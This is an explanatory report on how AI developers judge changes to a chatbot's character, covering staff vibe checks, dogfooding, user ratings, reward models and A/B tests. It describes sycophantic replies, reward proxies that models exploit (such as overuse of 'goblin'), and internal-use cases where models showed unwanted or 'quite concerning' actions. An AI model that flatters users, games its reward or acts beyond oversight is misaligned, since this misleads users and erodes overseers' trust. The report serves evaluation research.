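# How AI developers judge changes to a model's character: staff review, user ratings, A/B tests and leaderboards

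## What is being judged, and how a release decision is made

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies. Their developers update these models often, sometimes several times a year, and an update can change how a chatbot treats people as well as what it can do. It may become warmer, blunter or quicker to agree. Before each release, the developer has to decide whether such a change is an improvement, and there is no answer key to check against, as there is for a mathematics test. Developers rely instead on staff conversations with the model, user ratings, experiments on live users, public rankings and, after release, complaints. Most of the detailed public record of how they do this comes from OpenAI and Meta.

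### Character and tone

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put his savings into a café that will sell only cold soup, in a town with long winters, and attaches his figures. Two versions of the chatbot both call the idea wonderfully original. The first adds that his passion comes through in every line and that he should trust his instincts. The second says that because it can see the care he put into the menu, it has to point out that his figures assume ninety customers a day in January. It asks whether he could run a stall for one summer before he signs the lease.

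Both replies are equally warm, but only the one that mentions January is honest. The warm phrasing is a matter of tone, the surface manner of a reply, which can be friendly, terse or chatty. Whether the chatbot raises the problem is a matter of character, the stable pattern in how a model treats people and questions, including its honesty, warmth, restraint and willingness to disagree. Warmth is part of character when it is steady care for the person over many conversations, rather than a kind turn of phrase. Leaving January out is an example of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, through flattery, agreement or validation, in a way that misleads them or harms their interests.

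A single reply is enough to judge a model's tone but not its character, because one honest answer about soup is little evidence of how the model will handle a medical worry or a quarrel between friends. A developer can also change tone without changing character. For example, a curt version of the warning about January would be just as honest.

Others define character differently. *Character training*, an early 2025 essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, defines character training as work on the manner of a response rather than its content. By that definition, the two café replies hardly differ in character, and the difference that matters most to the man with the savings doesn't count. Meta's researchers use "character" to mean the invented personas that Instagram and WhatsApp users create and chat with.

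### How a model's character changes

After a language model's first training on text, developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Most changes to its character happen at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

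The score combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. According to OpenAI, these signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Changing the weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if nobody has told the model to flatter. In an invented example, the honest café reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user liking, and the flattering one scores 0.3 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and liking 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.75 to 0.48. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60.

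An update usually combines several changes. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each often included many small adjustments that the company had tested separately. Separate tests can miss the combined effect. In the invented example, the honest reply stays ahead if one change lowers the weight on accuracy from 0.7 to 0.55, and the same is true of a second change of that size on its own. Together, the two changes lower the weight to 0.4, which puts the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI's early assessment of its failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

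Anthropic has trained for character traits more directly. According to Interconnects, the company added "character training" with Claude 3, aiming at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, explained the procedure on a podcast. She writes descriptions of the traits. The model then generates relevant questions that a user might ask, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the description. The process uses no human ratings, though Anthropic's researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

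The quickest way to change a model's character is to edit its system prompt, which requires no training. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on testing that accompanies a release), Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than it did through the programming interface without a prompt. Tests run without the system prompt therefore don't quite show how the model behaves for the site's users.

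### Reward models, proxies and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more replies than any staff could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval, and use its score to train or select the chatbot. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built one for its social chat products. Annotators compared two replies to the same conversation and picked the more engaging. The reward model r gives each reply a number, and the gap between two numbers stands for the chance that a person would pick reply A over reply B:

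P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an annotator is equally likely to choose either reply. A gap of 1 means about a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. After that, it can score replies that no person has seen. But if annotators tend to choose longer replies, the reward model will learn to give longer replies higher scores. To limit this, Meta's team filtered its comparisons by differences in length and emoji count.

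A reward model's score is a proxy, which developers use because the quality they care about is hard to measure directly. The score is useful as long as it tracks quality. Over-optimisation means training the model to raise the score past the point where it does. The model learns to give replies that score well for reasons nobody intended, and the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

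Meta has published an unusually clear measurement of this. For the twelfth version of its social chat model, Nie and colleagues report that the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. Successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testing, the new model won only 43.7% of the time, so by that measure it was worse than its predecessor. After it was released to live users, engagement depth (how much active users used the product) fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth (how regularly people used it at all) barely changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, which makes sense because the reward model's score is only a proxy for how users will respond.

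Meta's experiment treated engagement as the target and the reward model as a proxy for it. But if the question is whether the chatbot treats people well, engagement is itself a proxy, and the experiment did not test how good a proxy it is. Even a reward model that predicted engagement perfectly would not show whether more engagement is desirable.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in metaphors. OpenAI had offered users a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt that asked for playful language, and had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them, so creature words had become a proxy for playfulness. OpenAI applied the reward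 only to the Nerdy setting, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's outputs then went back into fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit.

Goblins are easy to count once somebody thinks of counting them. A slight rise in the readiness to agree has no such telltale word.

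### From candidate to release at OpenAI

The fullest description of a review process is the one OpenAI gave in May 2025. A candidate model went through four kinds of check.

Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, without live users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and it called them a proxy for how useful the model would be. Internal experts also did spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers spent significant time talking to each new model and judged whether it felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that this involves judgement and taste.

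OpenAI's safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could use the model to cause direct harm, but they also covered its answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. For its most capable models, OpenAI added tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its failures. Finally, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to the old or the new version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

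OpenAI labeled only its safety evaluations "blocking". It also tested for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. Managers could hold a model back over a poor vibe check, but no rule required them to. A model could therefore meet every formal condition for release even if the people who knew it best thought it failed on character. After the April failure, OpenAI committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good.

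### What the other developers have published

Anthropic assesses character explicitly, and largely with automated tools. The contents of one of its 2026 system cards list the evidence for the alignment assessment, which covers whether a model behaves as intended: reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of use inside the company, a review of training data, and an automated behavioural audit with results on misleading users and on "character traits". In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage or moralise too much. Pushing a model away from flattery may make it scold more, and a single score for agreeableness would hide that trade-off. Anthropic still released Sonnet 5, so a small regression in a character trait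 is evidently not enough to stop a launch there. Customers with early access also ran their own tests, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a launch announcement from June 2026, quotes their feedback.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a body called the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases, and experts review launches against standards of responsibility. Google's description of the review covers risks and whether safeguards contain them, but includes no step in which staff talk to Gemini and judge its personality. Google claims that Gemini 3 made gains in reducing sycophancy, but gives no figure beside the claim. Google DeepMind's more recent *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is an August model card, a shorter document similar to a system card. Its row for "tone" is an automated score for the tone in which the model refuses requests.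 It has no result for sycophancy or personality, and the required launch thresholds it mentions are for child safety. It is also hard to know how far users' reactions shape Gemini in training, because Google does not name the sources of usage data behind its flagship model, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university index of what developers disclose.

Meta's account covers versions of its social chat characters deployed up to April 2025. Nie and colleagues evaluated candidate models with standard benchmarks, side-by-side comparisons by people, reward-model win rates and custom measures, and ran A/B tests on live users to find out whether engagement rose. Only models that passed automated safety evaluation and red teaming went into production. The main custom measures they list include false refusals, preachy tone, repetitive phrasing, positive sentiment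 and emoji use. None of these measures honesty or flattery. So, like OpenAI in early 2025, Meta had a separate safety check for releases but no such check for honesty towards the user.

xAI has described a process that leans on other models and on the public. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) the company explains that it optimised style and personality by reinforcement learning, with advanced reasoning models in the role of reward models. From 1 to 14 November 2025 it sent preliminary versions, unannounced, to a growing share of live users and ran blind comparisons with the existing model; the new one won 64.78% of them. For emotional intelligence xAI cited EQ-Bench3, a set of 45 role-play scenarios in which another language model does the judging (Claude Sonnet 3.7, a competitor's product). The announcement describes no hands-on review by staff. Dishonesty does get attention elsewhere: xAI's *Grok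 4 Model Card* (2025) puts the main weight on measuring and reducing deceptive responses, and xAI adds there that its safeguards for political objectivity also keep the model from being overly sycophantic. For refusals, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) again has a separate model do the grading.

Staff at Google and xAI may well spend weeks talking to each candidate model, but neither company describes doing so in its account of these releases. Outsiders can only guess whether it happens, so they can't assess the staff's judgement.

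### Four questions for any piece of evidence

A vibe check, a thumbs-up and an A/B test are very different, and it helps to ask the same questions about each: whose judgement it is, what period it covers, which trait it concerns, and whether the result would look different if the character were bad.

The man with the café can stand in for all users here. The reply is for him, so his opinion has a claim that no annotator's has, but he is also the person who most wants to hear yes. A model designer at OpenAI has no savings at stake and knows what flattery looks like, but shares an employer, and perhaps a taste, with everyone else who tests the model. The man may be delighted with the flattering reply tonight and feel differently about it in February, and most users rate a reply soon after reading it. His thumbs-up might be for the kindness, the speed, the formatting or the agreement, so a developer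 who reads it as approval of the chatbot's character is making an assumption.

The most demanding question is whether the evidence would look different. Evidence helps to tell a good character from a bad one only if it is more likely to appear with one than with the other. Suppose 80% of users who rate the honest version give it a thumbs-up, and so do 80% of those who rate the flattering version. The developer then can't use the ratings to tell which version is honest, however many it collects. If the flattering version gets 85%, the ratings favor the wrong version, and a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the mistake.

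## Hands-on review and everyday use by staff

A company's staff are the first people to use its new model. A few of them try it out and form an informal impression, which is called a vibe check. Others use it in their everyday work before its release, which is called dogfooding, and notice the model mainly when it does something odd. Both practices are good at finding faults that nobody thought to test for, but finding none is weak evidence that the model has none.

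### The vibe check

OpenAI relies on vibe checks to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. It hasn't published how many testers it uses, what they type or how long they must spend before judging the model. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert (2025) describes the work as vibe tests plus a review of particular prompts for weird behaviour. Lambert calls OpenAI's review process as a whole standard practice.

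The testers know the Model Spec thoroughly, but it can't settle every case. It discourages sycophancy, so a tester who plays the man with the soup café knows that the chatbot ought to mention January. But two people who accept every line of the Model Spec could disagree about whether to do so in the first sentence or after a kind word about the menu, and whether to repeat the warning if he brushes it aside. For such questions, testers rely on "judgment and taste", which OpenAI explains as trusting how the model feels in real use. The drawback is that a colleague who disagrees has no rule to check the verdict against.

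Testers can find it hard to trust their own taste. Lambert writes that weird models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to say what is off about one. Testers may end up trying to convince themselves that the model is good or bad. He estimates that the same release also comes with hundreds of other signals, and he thinks researchers and engineers almost by nature trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

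OpenAI weighs testers' opinions against other results when it decides whether to launch a model. In April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o even though some testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI has since promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, but it hasn't said how many testers would need to have doubts to stop a release.

Outsiders seldom see what such testers think. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and it added a new, largely qualitative section on users' experiences to the model's system card. *Section 7*, an outside summary of that part of the card, describes it as observations from employees in various roles, which Anthropic offers as illustration and not as evidence. Anthropic also let the model read the staff's internal Slack discussions about it and asked it to describe its own habits.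 The company was right to be cautious about treating this material as evidence, since readers can't know which impressions it left out.

### How users test by feel

More is known about how users do this. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly half were experts in AI or machine learning, nearly half had other technical jobs, and 92% used AI tools every day. Most (82%) had vibe-tested a model, which the paper loosely defines as judging it by interacting with it directly, using one's own prompts or tasks. Most often, people tried a task from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what they expected from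 its benchmark scores.

Fifty-one enthusiasts can't represent the general public, but they are probably similar to the staff of an AI company. They mostly look at whether the model does the work correctly.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. They used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out each separate test, and then checked the results by hand. They concluded from the survey and the comparisons that vibe-testing is personal in two ways, because people choose both what to ask and what to value in the answer. Their list of eleven things people value includes clarity, tone, mental effort and trustworthiness, but not whether the model will disagree with the user.

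Itzhak and colleagues used coding problems to test how much the personal part matters. They invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, each with preferences about answers. One language model rewrote the problems as each user might have phrased them, and other models compared two chatbots' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests for correct code, it won. Otherwise, the judging models chose between the two. As a control, the team also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

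The share of comparisons won by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 depended heavily on who was judging and how the question was put:

| Opponent | Imaginary user | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Personal rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
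| GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The column for the original problems matters most for staff review, because there the beginner and the developer judged answers to identical prompts and reached nearly opposite verdicts. Itzhak and colleagues looked at some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 was often concise and went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B was wordier and more like a tutor. If all the testers were advanced developers, they could approve GPT-5.1 without ever learning that beginners found it curt.

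The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers invented the users and wrote their preferences, which built in some disagreement. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also on the panel of automated judges that evaluated them. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons, which the team had chosen partly because they were short and the automated judges agreed on them. The students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but the check was inconclusive on the personal rewordings. The large reversal in the beginner's rows therefore depends on judges that nobody has properly validated for that task. The experiment also left out the categories of stability and safety, and it used single answers to coding problems, which are poorly suited to studying character.

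### Measuring a felt difference

Suppose several testers agree that a new model feels chummier than the old one. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, describe a system for turning that kind of impression into numbers. They define a vibe as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way that people can perceive, such as from formal to friendly. For each prompt p, a judge compares the replies of models A and B and gives a score v(p). The score is 1 if A's reply is higher on the axis, −1 if B's is, and 0 if they are level or the axis doesn't apply. The separability score is the average over all the prompts in a set D:

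separability = (1/|D|) × Σ v(p)

If A is friendlier on 60 of 100 prompts, B is friendlier on 20, and the other 20 are ties, the score is 0.40. A score near zero means neither model is consistently friendlier.

Different judges must also agree about a vibe for it to be useful. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Finally, a useful vibe should help predict which reply people prefer.

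The system finds its own axes by having GPT-4o read a few pairs of replies at a time and propose ways in which the two models differ. Two other language models then score the pairs on each axis twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time, because such judges can favour a reply for its position. The system drops an axis if kappa is below 0.2 or separability is below 0.05. It then goes back to the replies it still attributes to the wrong model and looks for differences it has missed.

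Dunlap and colleagues tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' replies. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Using the ten best vibes, they could tell which model had written a reply 80% of the time, but could predict the voter's choice only 61% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time either way. Voters tended to like that Llama was funnier, used more bold and italic type and said less about ethics. A ready-made list of ten common traits predicted votes about as well as the discovered ones, but was worse at telling the models apart (72%).

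Preferences also varied by subject. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with more votes in writing and general chat, but with fewer in science, mathematics and coding, where logical rigour mattered most. A tester who mainly writes code may therefore mark a model down for a manner that other people enjoy.

VibeCheck compared its findings with an earlier study in which 200 annotators described how ChatGPT's answers differed from people's. It recovered most of their list, including ChatGPT's formality, length and caution about giving advice. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, and that it takes questions literally where people can infer a hidden meaning. These omissions matter for judging character because they have more to do with honesty and care than anything VibeCheck found. A made-up fact can read just like a true one, so a judge who compares how two replies come across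 has no reason to mark it. The problem with the flattering café reply is also hard to spot, because the reply is fluent and warm and only somebody who has read the figures knows what it left out.

Dunlap and colleagues also acknowledge that running the system twice can produce different vibes, that the cheap models it uses as judges are often wrong, and that a trait associated with votes may not be the reason for them. For instance, people may find an accurate reply engaging because it is clear. Human testers can make the same mistake. Still, when a developer's staff say that a new model is too chummy, a rough count over a few hundred prompts is a better way to settle the question than arguing about it.

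### What everyday use has revealed

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for the words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody would have thought to test for these words in advance, so OpenAI depended on the researcher noticing them.

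OpenAI still did not trace the cause until months later, after the launch of GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. When staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed its references to goblins, and the company added an instruction to the prompt to reduce them. Staff probably spotted the problem quickly because they already knew about it from earlier models.

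Everyday use has also exposed more serious misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole course of work instead of single actions, then restored limited access. The unwanted behaviour appeared during long tasks, which a tester chatting with the model for an afternoon would never set. Monitoring mattered too, because busy staff can't be relied on to watch a model for hours.

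Good behaviour can make that problem worse. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post about the release, quotes Anthropic's account of early internal use. Staff found the model so reliable that they gave it more freedom than earlier models and stepped in less often. It rarely failed, but when it did, some of its actions were quite concerning. As users come to trust a model, they check it less, so as faults become rarer, users also become less likely to notice them.

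### What everyday use has missed

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that its own staff missed. Both faults made Claude's work worse, and neither was strictly a change in character. But a slight change in character would likewise be intermittent, small and easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's replies had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. The company's engineers normally make spot checks and release changes to small "canary" groups first. They also ran evaluations, but these missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Privacy rules made the bugs harder to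 find because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported. Users' reports eventually helped Anthropic isolate the bugs.

Anthropic did not say then whether its staff had been using the same version of Claude as everybody else. The question came up the following spring, when users complained about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Fortune (2026) described a weeks-long decline and a slow response from the company. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the decline to three separate changes. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

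In one case, staff measured a tradeoff correctly but misjudged what users would prefer. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium. In internal testing, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the tradeoff had seemed worthwhile. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent and that they would rather have the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

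Another was a bug, introduced on 26 March. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, the tool cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

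The last change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran and released it on 16 April. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop of that size is hard to notice in ordinary work, where tasks vary and nobody sees the answer the old prompt would have produced.

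Anthropic promised, among other remedies, that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. This implies that at least some staff had not been using the public build, though the company gives no figures. Lambert had raised a similar worry about the industry a year earlier, writing that people in leading laboratories often use clever prompts or special model versions, so what they see is closer to the best possible performance than to the average user's experience. Using the public build should help, but it would not have revealed every problem here. The display change hid the bug in public builds too, and weeks of internal testing had not exposed the harm from the instruction to be brief.

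### How many conversations are enough

Even testers who use exactly the right version may never meet a rare fault. If a fault turns up in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1 conversation out of 500, a team that holds 200 conversations has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. To have a 95% chance, the team would need about 1,500 conversations. Yet the same fault would appear about 2,000 times in a million conversations.

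The sum also works in reverse. If a team holds 200 conversations and sees no fault, what is the highest rate that this result leaves reasonably possible? Setting (1 − p)²⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.015. With 95% confidence, then, the team can rule out only rates above about 1.5%, or 15,000 conversations in a million. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of conversations.)

All of this assumes that testers recognise the fault when they see it, which is difficult with flattery. If a tester notices only one flattering reply in four, the chance of catching the 1-in-500 fault in 200 conversations falls from 33% to about 10%. The highest fault rate consistent with finding no flattery in those conversations rises to about 6%.

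The assumption of independence is also doubtful. When Anthropic's bug was sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, 200 independent requests would have had an 80% chance of including at least one misrouted request. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore met the fault repeatedly and others not at all, and a small group of testers could easily all have missed it. Similarly, ten testers who try much the same prompts learn less from 200 conversations than they would from 200 varied ones.

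Many changes in character are shifts in how often a model does something it already did. Suppose the old model flattered the user in 10% of conversations about personal plans, and the new one does so in 15%. In 200 such conversations with each, a tester would expect 20 flattering replies from the old model and 30 from the new. The difference of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so even a tester who counted every case couldn't be confident that the model had changed. A tester who relied on a general impression would be even less likely to detect the increase, which would mean 50,000 more flattering replies per million such conversations.

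Despite these figures, vibe checks are still useful for finding common faults. A fault that occurs in one conversation out of five will almost certainly appear within an afternoon, and if people can notice it, hands-on testing is the quickest way to find it. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence than finding one, and it applies only to the kinds of conversation the testers had.

### The testers and their warnings

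Staff conversations with a model are probably quite different from the public's. Employees use it heavily for work, and few will ask it about a failing marriage or a frightening diagnosis, especially on a system their colleagues may monitor. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus for the company. Testers can invent a crisis, but they don't push back, plead or return late at night as a desperate person might. Invented conversations also tend to be short, so testers can miss a model that holds to an honest opinion for five messages but gives it up at the fortieth.

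Because the testers are colleagues, agreement among ten of them is also weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. The contrast between the beginner and the developer suggests how much a narrow group could miss. A company could include teachers, nurses or shopkeepers, but it would also have to ask them a clear question about the model's character. Meta gave the annotators who compared replies a clear question, but it asked which reply was more engaging.

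OpenAI doesn't mention hiding from its testers which model is new. Testers who know may look harder for faults in the new model, or judge it leniently because a friend built it. Hiding the names and mixing in conversations with the old version would take little effort. A tester who knows the old model well may still recognise its manner within a few replies, much as VibeCheck could usually tell Llama from its rivals. To check for this, the company could ask testers to guess which model they had, and see whether those who guessed right gave different verdicts.

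When testers are uneasy about a model but its numbers are good, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who holds that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, typically because the company is measuring the wrong thing. But people tend to remember the cases in which the anecdotes were right, because companies write postmortems about warnings they ignored and not about the many times a tester disliked a model that turned out to be fine.

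Testers' objections are more useful when fewer of them are false alarms. Suppose 20 out of 100 updates are bad for users, and testers object to 16 of those 20. If they also object to 8 of the 80 good updates, two-thirds of their objections are justified, and a developer would be foolish to ignore them. If they object to 40 of the good updates, fewer than a third are justified, and a developer that stopped for every objection would mostly be holding back improvements. No developer has published such figures for its own testers, so outsiders don't know how good their evidence is. This makes OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence hard to judge. A developer could measure its testers' accuracy by having each one write down a verdict, with reasons, before seeing any other results, and then comparing those verdicts with what it learns about the model in the months after release.

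## Thumbs, hearts and other ratings given in the product

Staff testers can only guess how the public will respond to a new model. Once the model is live, users can rate a reply by tapping a thumb or a heart, which gives the developer opinions from people who may be asking about their own savings or marriages. These ratings are called explicit feedback because users choose to give them. Developers use them both to judge a model and to train the next one. But few users rate replies, and a tap doesn't show why the user liked or disliked one.

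### Who rates

Users rarely rate replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of replies from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, receive a heart. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of 372 people using a chat tool for programmers, users rated about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated a request 10,337 times and reworded one 4,773 times, so most of the dissatisfaction did not show up as dislikes.

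Developers can learn more from repeated requests than from dislikes, but mainly about replies that failed to do the job. The man with the soup café has no reason to ask again after a flattering answer, because as far as he can tell, the chatbot has answered his question.

Less is known about who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had made serious use of AI or data science tools before they tried ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than occasional ones to use the thumbs ratings. Just over half of the people who used the thumbs said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. If that is roughly true, a small group of enthusiasts supplies a large share of the ratings. Among the 78 who had never given feedback,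 the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

The survey also asked 152 people who had written comments why they did so. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on a particular use or report a bug. Social or ethical concerns were the least common motive. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that their sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor its raters, and it dates from the product's first six months. Still, it suggests that people who rate a reply are usually thinking about whether it worked. Hong and colleagues found much the same three years later. Verbosity was the most common fault in their negative cases, and accuracy was the most common merit in their positive ones.

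How a conversation went also affects whether the user rates it at all. Let q be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, u the chance that a satisfied user rates, and d the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If satisfied users always give a thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones a thumbs-down, then

share of ratings that are thumbs-up = qu / (qu + (1 − q)d)

A model's approval rate can rise without more users being satisfied, because it depends on who chooses to rate. Suppose 90% of conversations satisfy the user, and 0.2% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. In 100,000 conversations, the developer gets 180 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 47%. If a friendlier version satisfies no more users but leads 0.3% of satisfied users to rate, the thumbs-up rise to 270 and the approval rate to 57%.

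In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used a simulation to measure how large this error can get. They took a public set of replies that GPT-4 had scored, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some replies than others. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Without those figures, the corrected estimates were still off by 22 to 33 points. The researchers, who work at Cisco, also mention a live product whose ratings implied 34% quality when the true figure was 83%, but their source is their own earlier filing.

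A developer comparing two versions of a model can ignore much of this bias if it affects both equally. A change of character could well make the bias unequal, as it does with the chummier version in the example.

### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a user's rating becomes part of a model's training. They first had to choose a type of rating, and wanted one that was frequent enough, easy to interpret as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that such choices often begin with "vibes".

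To test whether the ratings were linked to satisfaction, the researchers checked whether new users of Meta AI were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day ratio of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up (1.05) and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down (0.93). Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 31.6%.

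Hearts are a proxy for retention, which is itself only a proxy. The link between them is weak, because ten percentage points is an enormous difference when the average reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart. It is also only an association, as people who already enjoy chatbots are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back. The analysis allowed for several differences between users, such as how many prompts they wrote on the first day, but it can't show that earning more hearts makes anybody stay.

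Next, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts. They collected a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of history, and labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. In ordinary traffic, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody will ever give a heart. The team therefore included far more hearted replies than occur naturally, so that they made up 10% of the training examples. For each reply, the model outputs a probability p of a heart, and training reduces the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, where y is the label:

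loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

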